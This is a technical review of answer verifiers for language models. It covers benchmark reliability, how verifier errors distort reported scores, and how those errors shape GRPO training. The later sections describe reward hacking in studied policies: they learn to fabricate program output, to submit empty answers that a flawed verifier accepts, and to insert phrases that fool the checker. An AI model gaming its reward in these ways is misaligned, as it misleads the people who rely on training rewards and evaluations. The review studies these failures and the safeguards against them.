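The rules in checking code need upkeep. One revision to AutoVerifier concerned a corn genetics question where the reference was the genotype AaCCRr and the response was AaCCrr. Capital letters distinguish variants of a gene here, so the response is wrong, but converting both strings to lower case makes them identical. The revised module preserves the case of such identifiers and abstains if the reference appears anywhere in the response. Finding this fault took suitable labelled examples, and a new subject will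 need its own. Each new rule can also interfere with old ones, because the modules run in a fixed order and the first verdict is final. Zhao and colleagues recommend version control for the rules and continuous replay tests as new answer formats appear.

CoSineVerifier needs less of this work because it can write a program for a comparison that nobody anticipated. Changes to its conventions are harder to test, because a new instruction in the prompt might affect any verdict. Neither team tried combining the approaches, but developers could let code modules settle the simple cases and send the rest to a tool-using verifier.

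### Errors that remain

A calculator cannot help if the verifier extracts the wrong final answer from a response. In the coin example, a verifier that passes 1/3 to the program instead of 0.5 will still reject a correct response. AutoVerifier's code can make the same mistake, so it abstains when it finds more than one possible final answer.

A verifier can also make mistakes when it translates a comparison into code. One of Feng and colleagues' published examples asks for the energy of a molecule's lowest empty electron orbital. The reference is 5.48 × 10²² eV per mole and the response is −7.00 kJ per mole. The verifier dropped the minus sign, entered 7.0 kJ into the converter and got 4.37 × 10²² eV. It correctly rejected the response, but only because the sizes also differed. If the response had been −8.78 kJ per mole, the same mistake would have led to a false acceptance.

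In the RNA example, the verifier's program swaps two names, storing the response as "correct" and the reference as "candidate". The swap doesn't affect a test of equality, but a test with a relative tolerance would measure the error relative to the response instead of the reference.

Mistakes like these produce no error message, because the program runs normally. Training TIR-Judge reduced syntax errors in its code from about 5% to 1.2%, but that figure doesn't count programs that run and calculate the wrong thing. An easy safeguard is to have ordinary software copy the extracted answer and the reference into the tool call, so the model cannot drop a sign or swap the two.

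The tool can also be wrong. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) secretly replaced one tool result with a plausible false one while two Claude models solved 31 mathematics problems. Accuracy fell from 100% to 72.4% for Haiku 4.5 and to 81.5% for Sonnet 5. When the models had to recheck their work before submitting, both returned to 100%. An optional, separate checking tool helped little because the models seldom used it.

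These were solvers, not answer verifiers, and the problems were easy enough to do mentally. The false result also appeared only once, so repeating the call was enough to get the true one. A permanent bug, such as a wrong conversion factor, would return the same false result every time. Testing the tool on known conversions is a better way to catch such a bug, and developers can do this whenever they update it.

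Unneeded tool calls mostly waste time, but they can also reduce accuracy. Xu, Chen and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did worse with tools because it kept making calls until it reached the limit, and in some cases never finished its judgement. A verifier needs a limit on calls and a rule for what happens when it reaches that limit, such as sending the case to another model.

Exact calculation also does not fix a bad rule for comparing answers. CoSineVerifier is prompted to ignore missing units and to accept mathematical answers that agree after rounding to two decimal places. The rounding rule works for 2.909 and 32/11 but, like any absolute tolerance, fails for very small quantities. For example, 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ J and 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ J both round to 0.00. The tool call should therefore use the unit and tolerance recorded with each reference answer.

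## Measuring a verifier before relying on it

Developers usually start choosing a verifier by comparing published benchmark scores. These scores can rule out weak verifiers, but they are poor predictors of how often a verifier will be wrong on a developer's own responses.

### The main benchmarks

All the main benchmarks use labels based on human judgement. They differ mainly in how their makers chose the items.

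| Benchmark | Items | Subjects | Responses from | Choice of items | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerifyBench | 2,000 | general, logical and mathematical reasoning | 22 models | one right and one wrong response per question | 50% |
| VerifyBench-Hard | 1,000 | the same | 18 open models | five judges split three to two | 29% |
| VerifierBench | 2,817 | reasoning, mathematics, knowledge, science | 53 models | mostly disputed cases | 39% |
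| SCI-VerifyBench | 2,500 | mathematics, three sciences, general questions | 8 models, plus 30% rewritten answers | the most disputed cases | about 50% |
| Cross-domain VerifyBench | 3,989 | mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology | QwQ-32B only | one response per question | 45% |

Two of these benchmarks are called VerifyBench. Yan and colleagues built one, including its hard subset, from 41 public sources, to resemble the questions a verifier handles when it supplies rewards. The other, by Li, Li and colleagues (2025), contains university-level and competition questions. Zheng and colleagues swap the contents of the two when they review earlier work. Below, "VerifyBench" means the one by Yan and colleagues.

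In the cross-domain benchmark, Li and colleagues gave each verifier either the whole response or only the boxed final answer, and allowed it either 8 or about 4,000 output tokens. With 8 tokens, reasoning models such as Qwen3-14B never produced a verdict. With 4,000 tokens and the whole response, Qwen3-14B had the highest overall accuracy, 91.1%, compared with 90.9% for the best xVerify model. Every model used xVerify's prompt, which probably helped the xVerify models. Li and colleagues describe about 1,000 questions per subject, but their published percentages imply that they scored only 249 in biology.

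### Why a score does not carry over

A verifier can score well on one benchmark and poorly on another. In Chen and colleagues' tests, xVerify models of several sizes scored between 92% and 96% on mathematics from datasets they had not trained on, but in Liu and colleagues' tests, xVerify-8B scored 64.3% on the mathematics in VerifierBench.

Much of this gap probably comes from the choice of items, since Liu and colleagues removed most of the easy cases and Chen and colleagues kept them. Suppose that judges disagree about 6% of a model's responses, and that a verifier is right on 80% of these and 99.5% of the rest. It would score 80% on a benchmark of disputed cases but 98.3% on all responses. To calculate the second figure from the first, a developer would also need to know the share of disputed cases and the verifier's accuracy on the rest.

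VerifyBench-Hard shows how strongly selection can affect a score. Yan and colleagues had five models judge about 1.45 million responses and kept cases where the verdicts split three to two. Two or three of the five models were therefore wrong on each item, so their average accuracy had to be between 40% and 60%. The published average is 60.6%, presumably because a few verdicts changed when the models ran again. The same five models average 91% on the ordinary VerifyBench.

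This limit doesn't apply to models that took no part in selecting the hard set. GPT-OSS-120B, which took no part, scored 87.9% on that set, while Qwen3-32B, one of the five models used in the selection, scored 71.8%. Both scored about 95.8% on the ordinary set. Part of the gap on the hard set comes from how the set was made, so a developer who looked only at that set would overestimate GPT-OSS-120B's advantage as a verifier.

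The ranking of two verifiers can also reverse between test sets. On VerifyBench, GPT-4o scored 93.2% and the rule-based Math-Verify 67.0%, but on the hard set GPT-4o scored 72.6% and Math-Verify 76.0%. Math-Verify's errors are mostly rejections of right answers, which lower its score less on the hard set because 71% of the answers there are wrong.

GPT-5's score on SCI-VerifyBench depends heavily on the share of rewritten answers. It scored 82.6% on the 500 mathematics items, but Zheng and colleagues report that it scored below 50% on rewritten answers in mathematics. If that figure refers to the 150 rewrites among the 500 items, GPT-5 must have judged at least 96% of the real responses correctly. Its mathematics score would then have ranged from below 50% with only rewrites to over 96% with none.

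### One verifier, several scores

Different teams report different scores for the same model, even on the same benchmark. The table gives accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard as measured by four teams.

| Verifier | Yan and colleagues | Feng and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B | 83.1% | 83.3% | 83.2% | 83.2% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 87.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% | 89.7% |
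| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.3% | 84.7% | 85.9% | |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4% | 80.3% | 83.4% | |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.4% | | 85.2% | 78.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.7% | 77.2% | 85.2% | |

The two specialised verifiers come with their own prompts, and their scores differ by less than two points. For general-purpose models, each team chooses its own prompt and settings. GPT-OSS-20B's scores are still stable, but Llama-3.3-70B's differ by 30 points.

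A verifier's score can depend heavily on its prompt. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B scored 78.5% with their own prompt and about 63% with the one supplied with VerifyBench, close to the 62.4% that Yan and colleagues reported. When Zheng and colleagues let the model reason before giving its verdict, it scored 85.2%.

The way the hard set was selected probably adds to the differences for Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, because both were among the five judges that determined which items it included. The set is full of items that these models got wrong in one set-up. They make different mistakes in another set-up, so their scores rise.

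On the ordinary VerifyBench, CompassVerifier-32B scored 92.55% in Yan and colleagues' tests and 96.3% in Feng and colleagues', a difference of 75 verdicts out of 2,000. Feng and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces random variation but would not add almost four points. Both papers probably used the same items, since xVerify-8B scored about the same in each (92.0% and 92.5%). The most likely causes are differences in the prompt and in the handling of CompassVerifier's third verdict, "invalid", which must be converted into one of the benchmark's two labels.

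A published score is therefore a measurement of a model with a particular prompt, output limit and method of reading the verdict.

### How far to trust the labels

Benchmark labels contain errors too. Zhao and colleagues examined 80 AutoVerifier disagreements by hand, 20 from each of four benchmarks, and found that only 27 were verifier errors. The other 53 involved an ambiguous or incomplete reference, a question with several valid answers, or a probable mistake in the label or reference.

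The reviewers could see AutoVerifier's verdict when they sorted the cases, so the true number of doubtful labels may be lower. But even a much lower number would matter. AutoVerifier disagreed with the labels on about 585 of the 8,295 items in the four benchmarks. If two-thirds of those labels are doubtful, they make up nearly 5% of all the labels, and even one-third would be more than 2%.

AutoVerifier's leads over the best earlier scores are far smaller than that. They range from 0.10 points on VerifierBench to 0.53 on VerifyBench-Hard, and each amounts to three to six verdicts. Zhao and colleagues also scored only 978 of the 1,000 items in VerifyBench-Hard. Depending on the verdicts for the other 22, AutoVerifier's full score would be between 90.4% and 92.6%, a range that includes the 91.9% scored by the previous leader, CoSineVerifier. Differences of a few tenths of a point are therefore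 very weak evidence that one leading system is better than another.

Small differences can be real when both systems judge the same items. Adding code to AutoVerifier raised its VerifyBench score from 96.20% to 96.75%. The 95% confidence intervals of the two scores overlap widely, but the interval for the gain runs from 0.23 to 0.87 points. It is narrower because the two versions agree on most items, and only the rest affect the comparison. Readers can't calculate this interval for scores from separate papers unless both teams publish their individual verdicts.

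Choosing items by disagreement can also concentrate label errors. For SCI-VerifyBench, Zheng and colleagues favored items on which their human experts disagreed with the language models. An item that the experts mislabel and the models judge correctly looks just like a hard item, so it is more likely to enter the benchmark. Zheng and colleagues reduced this risk by accepting only items on which all the human experts agreed, but that doesn't remove mistakes the experts share.

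Agreement between models is no substitute for human labels. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) had open models audit 105 mathematical and scientific arguments that another system had already accepted. Each auditor accepted about 89% to 94% of them, so any two gave the same verdict most of the time. But two judges that each accept 90% of cases at random will agree on 82% of them, and the auditors' agreement, corrected for chance, was close to zero.

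### Correcting a measured score

Lee and colleagues' formula for the expected score shows how far a verifier's errors distort it. With p for the true share of right answers, FN for the false-rejection rate and FP for the false-acceptance rate, the formula becomes:

measured score = p(1 − FN) + (1 − p)FP

Suppose a verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers (its false positive rate, FP) and rejects 5% of right ones (its false negative rate, FN). A model that is right 90% of the time then scores 85.5 + 0.5 = 86%, and one that is right 30% of the time scores 28.5 + 3.5 = 32%. The measured gap between them is 54 points, though the true gap is 60. The two kinds of error cancel out when the model's true accuracy is FP/(FP + FN), which here is 50%.

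Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (measured score − FP) / (1 − FN − FP)

For the stronger model this is (0.86 − 0.05)/0.90 = 0.90, as it should be. But the correction can go wrong in several ways.

**Error rates from other data.** On a benchmark of disputed cases, a verifier might have a false negative rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 20%. Correcting the measured 86% with those rates gives (0.86 − 0.20)/0.70, or 94%. The true value is 90%, so the estimate goes from four points too low to four points too high.

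The correction can be wrong if the verifier's error rates change with the model. Suppose a new model is also right 90% of the time but writes its answers in an unusual form, so the verifier rejects 15% of the right ones. The model scores 77%, and correcting that score with the old error rates gives 80%, which is ten points too low. If the false-acceptance rate had risen to 15% instead, the corrected figure would be 91%, because a model this good gives few wrong answers for the verifier to accept. The false-rejection rate therefore matters most for strong models, and the false-acceptance rate for weak ones.

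**Too few labels make the corrected score imprecise.** If the rates in the first example came from 200 random responses, 180 right and 20 wrong, the uncertainty in those rates alone would make the corrected score uncertain by about 3 points either way, almost as much as the 4-point bias the correction removes.

The formula divides by J, so for a weak verifier with a J of 0.2, it multiplies every sampling error by five. It can also give impossible results, such as a negative share of right answers when the measured score is 4% and the estimated FP is 5%.

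The correction also can't fix a faulty reference answer if the labellers relied on the same one. It applies only to an average, so it doesn't show which verdicts were wrong.

### Testing a verifier on one's own responses

The best test set is a sample of the responses that the verifier will judge. Two people should label each response under written rules without seeing the verifier's verdict, and a third should settle disagreements. They should mark faulty questions and reference answers separately, so that these don't count as verifier errors.

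Taking half the sample from the accepted responses and half from the rejected ones makes better use of the labels when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose the verifier accepts 8,600 of 10,000 responses and rejects 1,400. People label 150 from each group and find that 1 of the accepted answers is wrong and 48 of the rejected ones are right. The estimated number of right answers is then:

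8,600 × 149/150 + 1,400 × 48/150 ≈ 8,991

The model's true accuracy is therefore about 90%, give or take roughly 1.5 points. Applying the correction formula with error rates from 300 random responses would leave an uncertainty of nearly 3 points. The direct estimate also doesn't depend on the verifier having the same error rates on other models, but it needs new labels for each model.

The same labels give a false-rejection rate of about 5% (448 of 8,991). They also suggest a false-acceptance rate of about 6%, but this estimate is based on the single wrong answer found among the accepted ones. Measuring a 5% false-acceptance rate to within 3 points takes about 200 wrong answers. If the model under test produces too few, the developer can add responses from weaker models, although their mistakes may be easier to spot.

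#### Reporting both error rates

A verifier can have high accuracy and still be useless. In Li and colleagues' physics results, Qwen2.5-7B has an accuracy of 86.7% with either output limit when it reads the whole response, but its recall is 98.2% with the short limit and 86.6% with the long one. The published percentages imply that 876 of the 997 physics items had right answers, which is enough to calculate the number of false acceptances.

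| Output limit | Accuracy | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 tokens | 86.7% | 16 of 876 | 117 of 121 | 0.01 |
| 4,000 tokens | 86.7% | 117 of 876 | 16 of 121 | 0.73 |

One of the recall figures is probably a mistake, because this model outputs its verdict directly and shouldn't need the extra tokens. The accuracy doesn't show which figure is wrong, because it is consistent both with a fairly good verifier and with one that accepts nearly everything. A verifier that accepted every answer would have scored 87.9%.

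#### Adding cases with known verdicts

Rewritten answers, like those in Xin's audit of rule-based checkers, can test forms that are rare in the sample. The developer can make them from responses that people have already marked as right. Some useful cases come from Yan and colleagues' error analysis, in which models often rejected responses that gave several values in a different order from the reference, or that left an expression unsimplified when the question did not ask for the simplest form.

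The results for rewrites belong in a separate table. The developer chooses the proportions of rewrites, so mixing them with real responses would change both error rates arbitrarily.

#### Breaking results down by type of answer

Two verifiers with the same overall score can suit different tasks. GPT-OSS-120B and CompassVerifier-32B both scored 87.9% on VerifyBench-Hard, where 43% of the questions are multiple choice. CompassVerifier-32B did better on those, by 95.6% to 92.6%, while GPT-OSS-120B did better on questions with numerical answers, by 84.1% to 80.6%. A developer whose questions all have numerical answers might prefer GPT-OSS-120B, though with only 252 numerical items the difference could be due to chance.

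Most breakdowns of a verifier's accuracy include groups too small to measure precisely. On VerifyBench, GPT-4o's accuracy was 98% for sets but 78% for equations. There are just 64 equations, so the 78% figure is uncertain by about 10 points either way. If a type of answer is common in the developer's own data, a larger sample of that type is needed.

Simple automatic checks tend to cover the types of answer that least need checking. Gupta and colleagues tested their answer grader by comparing its verdicts with those from matching option letters. The two agreed on all 72 answers that contained a recognisable option. The check could not cover the other 33 answers, which were in free form, the type for which a developer most needs a language model.

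#### Repeating the test

A verifier's error rates depend on which model it is judging, so a new model needs a new labeled sample. This sample can start with 50 responses that the verifier rejected. If about the same share of them are correct as before, and the verifier's acceptance rate has not changed much, the old error rates are probably still usable. If the share of correct answers has doubled, the developer should label a full sample before comparing the new model with the old one.

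The verifier also needs another test when its prompt, its version or the set of questions changes. If only the verifier or its prompt has changed, the developer can rerun the verifier on the responses people have already labelled, which takes almost no effort. Keeping some of the labelled responses out of prompt tuning prevents the developer from choosing a prompt that just happens to fit the ones used for tuning.

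## Using the verifier as a training reward

A policy trained on a verifier's rewards learns to repeat the responses the verifier marks correct. Most of the training runs described here use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each response against the policy's other responses to the same question. DAPO, the method used to train SCI-Verifier and CoSineVerifier, is a variant of GRPO.

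### One wrong verdict in a group

The policy generates a group of responses to a question, and the verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. As in DAPO, a response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The table gives the advantages for a group of eight responses, three of them right, when every verdict is correct and when the verifier makes one mistake.

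| Response | All verdicts correct | One right answer rejected | One wrong answer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | +1.29 | +1.73 | +1.00 |
| Right, rejected | | −0.58 | |
| Wrong, rejected | −0.77 | −0.58 | −1.00 |
| Wrong, accepted | | | +1.00 |

If the verifier rejects one of the three right answers, that answer's advantage falls from +1.29 to −0.58, so training discourages it as much as the wrong ones. The advantage of the two accepted answers rises to +1.73 because fewer answers in the group are accepted. The policy still learns to give right answers, but it favours the forms that the verifier accepts.

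Verifier errors have the largest effect on questions that should produce no update. If all eight responses are wrong, correct verdicts give them equal rewards, and GRPO makes no change. If the verifier accepts one of them by mistake, that response gets an advantage of +2.65, higher than any in the table. Even a rare false acceptance on a hard question therefore strongly reinforces the wrong behaviour. If only one response is right and the verifier rejects it, the rewards are all 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

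The verifier's mistakes also tend to cluster, because responses to the same question share a reference answer. If the verifier misinterprets that answer's notation, it may reject all the correct responses. Gupta and Joshi cite a measured correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures within groups of eight responses, though the shared difficulty of the question may explain part of this.

### Why random errors scale the signal by J

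A verifier's errors are random, in the sense used here, if the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is right. Let FP be the false-acceptance rate and FN the false-rejection rate. A right answer then earns 1 − FN on average and a wrong one earns FP. The difference between them is

(1 − FN) − FP = J

Subtracting the group mean removes the reward that right and wrong answers have in common, so only the difference between their average rewards affects learning. This difference is 1 with a perfect verifier, so random errors multiply the signal by J, the verifier's true positive rate minus its false positive rate.

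For example, take the group with three right answers out of eight and a verifier with 20% false acceptances and 10% false rejections. The average reward is 0.46. Right answers earn an expected 0.90, which is 0.44 above the average, whereas perfect verdicts would put them 0.625 above it. Wrong answers fall 0.26 below the average instead of 0.375. Both distances are 70% of what they would be with perfect verdicts, which matches the verifier's J of 0.70.

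The scaling is exact only before GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the verifier's errors also change. In a large group with the same share of right answers, the final signal would be about 68% of its proper size. On a hard question that the policy gets right 10% of the time, it would be 47%, because false acceptances add a lot of variation to rewards that should nearly all be 0.

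Experiments with random errors mostly show that models still learn, but more slowly, as expected. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, leaving J at 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without the errors. When half the rewards were reversed, making J 0, the model learned nothing.

But even when errors are random, J does not fully predict the result of training. In the same series, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, although J was 0.4. Training runs of fixed length with a penalty for moving away from the starting model have lost between 0.2 and 30.7 points, so slower learning can mean a worse final model. The balance between the two error rates also matters. In Rad and colleagues' programming experiments, training with a J of 0.3 gave a score of 16.0 when most errors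 were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 for perfect rewards.

### What better verifiers bought

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and changed only the verifier. One run used Math-Verify alone, and another used their hybrid of Math-Verify and a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They repeated the comparison on a second mathematical training set and on general science, with a different 1.5-billion-parameter model in the hybrid. The table gives the policy's best score in each run.

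| Training data | Test | Before training | Rules as reward | Hybrid as reward | Gain over rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | six mathematics benchmarks | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.3 | 2.3 |
| Skywork-OR1 | the same six | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 1.9 |
| General science | GPQA-Diamond | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 3.6 |

On DeepScaleR, training with the hybrid verifier scored 2.3 points higher than training with the rule-based one, but took 25.7% longer. The gap did not close as training went on, so running the rule-based version for longer would not have made up the difference. The gain was largest in general science, where Math-Verify rejects more than half of the right answers. However, that gain was 3.6 points on GPQA-Diamond, or only about seven of its 198 questions.

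Other hybrids and trained verifiers have brought similar or smaller gains over rules. Gupta and Joshi report a gain of 2.6 to 2.8 points for TinyV. They also cite a later version of the xVerify paper, in which using xVerify as the reward improved on Math-Verify by only 0.8 points. Yet xVerify is far more accurate than Math-Verify at judging a fixed set of answers.

Liu and colleagues found a much larger gain. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on difficult mathematics problems, using a different verifier for each run. The next table compares each verifier's accuracy on VerifierBench with the trained policy's scores, which are averaged over 32 responses per question.

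| Verifier used as reward | Accuracy on VerifierBench | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | 2.7 | 1.8 | 34.1 |
| Math-Verify | | 8.9 | 7.2 | 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 63.8% | 19.6 | 15.4 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.3% | 19.8 | 16.6 | 81.2 |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 87.5% | 21.2 | 17.3 | 82.2 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 90.8% | 21.2 | 17.2 | 83.3 |

CompassVerifier beat Math-Verify by 12.3 points on AIME 2024, but Liu and colleagues had removed every training problem with a whole-number answer, the kind that rules handle best. A developer with an ordinary mix of problems should expect a gain closer to the 2 or 3 points in the other studies. The differences among the language models were small. CompassVerifier's lead of 1.4 points over Qwen3-14B on AIME 2024 is less than half a question out of 30.

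Feng and colleagues started from a stronger policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, and trained it with GRPO on 42,000 competition problems. They report that using CoSineVerifier as the reward improved scores by 1.7 to 6.6 points on AIME 2024 and 1.8 to 6.0 on AIME 2025. They don't state which comparison produced each end of these ranges. The ranges most likely cover the margins over rival verifiers, with the margin over Math-Verify near the upper end, since they describe a clear gap between rule-based and model-based verifiers. They did not isolate the calculator's contribution, so the result doesn't show that better arithmetic in the verifier produced the gain.

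A policy's improvement over its starting point is weak evidence that the verifier is good. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark's problems, and most of the gain disappeared on the newer AIME 2025. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse, but 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model. The fair way to test a verifier is therefore to compare it with another verifier under the same training, preferably with more than one family of policy.

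### Why large gains in accuracy become small gains in training

CompassVerifier-32B scores 27 points higher than Qwen2.5-32B on VerifierBench, but a policy trained with it as the verifier scores only 1.6 points higher on AIME 2024. VerifierBench consists mostly of disputed cases, while a policy in training also produces many answers that are easy to judge, so the two verifiers' rewards differ much less than their benchmark scores.

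Improving a verifier that is already fairly good also raises J only a little. On the answers that Huang and colleagues collected from Skywork-OR1, adding a model to Math-Verify raised recall from 0.88 to 0.98, while false acceptances stayed rare. This makes the learning signal about 11% stronger. If the errors were random, training about 11% longer with Math-Verify alone would make up the difference.

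In practice, the missing rewards are concentrated on questions with complicated answers, and the policy may never earn a reward for solving some of these. This would explain why the rule-based run did not catch up. It also suggests that a better verifier helps most when the training data contain many such questions.

The policy can avoid some false rejections by changing how it writes. Gupta and Joshi note that policies trained with Math-Verify learned to put their answers in a box, where Math-Verify can extract them. A test on a fixed set of responses counts every unboxed answer that Math-Verify misses, but the policy may write very few unboxed answers after some training.

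A judge's accuracy roughly predicts whether training will improve or harm the policy. According to Gupta and Joshi, Yan and colleagues found that judges with accuracy of 81% or less left the policy worse than before training, while those with 92% or more improved it. If these figures come from the balanced VerifyBench, 81% accuracy corresponds to a J of 0.62. Random errors at that rate should have slowed learning, not reversed it, so the weaker judges probably made systematic errors that the policy could learn.

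These two figures should not be treated as minimum scores on other benchmarks. Qwen2.5-32B scored only 63.8% on VerifierBench, but training with it as the verifier still raised the policy's AIME 2024 score from 2.7 to 19.6.

### Errors that the policy can learn to produce

Systematic errors affect training differently from random ones, because the policy can change how often it triggers them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studied such errors on a task where a program can check every answer exactly. Two models learned to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers. The researchers built one kind of error at a time into the exact checker and trained each model for 500 steps, with four responses to each of 64 questions per step.

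The table gives the percentage of right answers on new questions after training. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 20.6% and OLMo3-7B scored 16.2%.

| Error built into the checker | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
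| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer that contains a harmless keyword | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer that contains a harmful keyword | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors hurt Qwen only slightly and OLMo more. False rejections hurt OLMo more than false acceptances did, the reverse of what Rad and colleagues found. J was 0.5 in both rows with random errors, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

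The models quickly learned to avoid the format that the checker rejected, and then trained almost normally. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English, and Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. It kept improving, even though the checker initially rejected almost all its correct answers. Models can't always adapt this way. When the checker accepted only the common format, OLMo finished nine points below its score with an exact checker. If a verifier rejects everything in some subject, the policy cannot learn that subject.

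#### A loose tolerance as a reward

Training stalled early when answers within 10% of the correct value were accepted. By about step 50, nearly every response, right or wrong, was close enough to earn a reward. Rewards were therefore equal within almost every group, which left GRPO no differences to learn from, and more exact calculation earned no extra reward.

The effect can be worse for a model that already gives nearly correct answers. Egashira and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model. It stopped improving at the tightest tolerance they tried, 0.01%, and its performance collapsed at every looser one.

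The task required exact sums, so every inexact answer was wrong. In a physics problem with rounded data, an answer within the rounding margin is correct, and accepting it does no harm. But a 5% tolerance that works well for ranking finished models may be too loose for training, because the policy will learn to be only as precise as the reward requires.

The shape of the accepted range matters as well as its width. When the researchers kept only the half above the right value, or only the half below it, the checker accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but the policies ended up worse, especially OLMo. A one-sided range seems to teach the policy to overestimate or underestimate consistently. Anyone choosing between the one-sided and two-sided checkers by their initial error rates, or by J, would have picked the one-sided checker, which did more damage.

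#### Why one keyword stalls training and another ruins it

Both keywords in the table earned a reward regardless of the answer, but only one was harmful. The harmless keyword was a way of opening a response, and the policy then solved the problem much as before. The harmful one appeared when the policy wrote out a computer program and made up its output, so rewarding it trained the policy to do this instead of calculating.

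To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a feature t:

C(t) = average of A* over the responses that contain t

Here A* is the advantage that a perfect verifier would give. C(t) is positive if responses with the feature tend to be better than other responses to the same question, and negative if they tend to be worse. The researchers then trained 51 policies, each with a checker that wrongly accepted a different three-word phrase. The next table shows four of the results.

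| Initial share of responses with the phrase | C(t) | Right answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

A phrase that fools the verifier and tends to appear in wrong answers ruins training if the policy already uses it often. If the phrase is rare, the policy usually drops it before the false rewards accumulate, and training succeeds. A phrase that fools the verifier but tends to appear in correct answers spreads whether it starts out common or rare, because rewards for correct answers also reinforce it. Eventually every response contains it and gets the same reward, so learning stops.

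An unreliable loophole is much less dangerous. When the checker accepted wrong answers containing the harmful keyword only half the time, the policies did not exploit the loophole and trained almost normally. These answers received an average reward of 0.5, while right answers always received 1, so calculating correctly still brought a higher reward. When the checker accepted them 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely.

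These experiments used simple, artificial errors, while a real verifier may have several errors that interact. The results did hold for a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo and for two other training algorithms.

#### Errors in the reference answers

If a reference answer is wrong, a verifier that compares correctly will reward responses that repeat the mistake and reject correct ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers replaced references with wrong answers that the model itself had produced. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. A mathematical correction for the error rates did not help, even when the researchers used the true rates. Rechecking the references was the only remedy that worked.

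### When a trained verifier fails in training

Huang and colleagues saw a real verifier fail in this way. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the reasoning model from their successful hybrid, on about 20,000 examples of good verification. This made it a better verifier by the usual tests, raising its average precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 on answers that Math-Verify had rejected.

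The verifier did worse as a training reward. After about 450 training steps on DeepScaleR, the reward jumped while the share of the policy's responses that were correct, according to GPT-4o's independent grading, kept falling. The policy's best score was 55.6, barely above the 55.0 from rules alone. On Skywork-OR1 it reached 55.5, three points below the rule-based run. In general science it reached 35.9, below its score before training.

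Some reasoning verifiers accept responses that are empty or contain no real answer, and the policy had found such a weakness.

The original model, before fine-tuning, caused no such failure. Huang and colleagues still found similar weaknesses in it, and suspect that the policy was too weak to discover them. A verifier that worked safely with one policy may therefore fail with a more capable one.

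### Safeguards

Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false acceptances during training, and each covered one task or a few models. The evidence for the safeguards below is therefore limited.

A verifier that outputs only a label writes no reasoning that a response could steer. Huang and colleagues also suggest that training on labels alone teaches a verifier to ignore irrelevant features of the text. To test this, they trained a policy with a 3-billion-parameter xVerify model in the hybrid. The rewards stayed within 0.004 of the independent check throughout, and the policy reached 21.7 on AIME 2024, at least as high as with any other verifier they tried on DeepScaleR.

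This result is encouraging, but it comes from one run with one policy. It also creates a dilemma for scientific answers, because reasoning and tools help a verifier with long formulas and unit conversions. Feng and colleagues report that the CoSineVerifier models led steadily during training, with no collapse, but they did not publish an independent check of the rewards. A developer who needs a reasoning verifier therefore has more reason to use the other safeguards.

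To check the training reward independently, Huang and colleagues had the policy answer 1,000 training questions at each saved checkpoint and asked GPT-4o to judge the responses. The comparison showed that their fine-tuned verifier had failed, although the training reward alone suggested sudden progress. In general science, the reward and GPT-4o's judgments began to diverge after about 200 steps, and the gap grew to about 0.2.

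This kind of check only detects a failure, so the developer still has to stop the run, return to a checkpoint from before the gap opened and change the verifier. The checking model should come from a different family than the verifier, since a model from the same family may accept the same bad responses.

Egashira and colleagues tested a stronger version, in which the trusted checker supplied the rewards on some of the training steps. When it was used on one step in ten, training that would otherwise have stalled was only delayed. Preventing a collapse required using it on half the steps. The policy usually kept the habit that earned false rewards, but learned to combine it with right answers. On steps without the trusted checker, every response earned a reward, so the policy was in effect learning only from the trusted checker's rewards.

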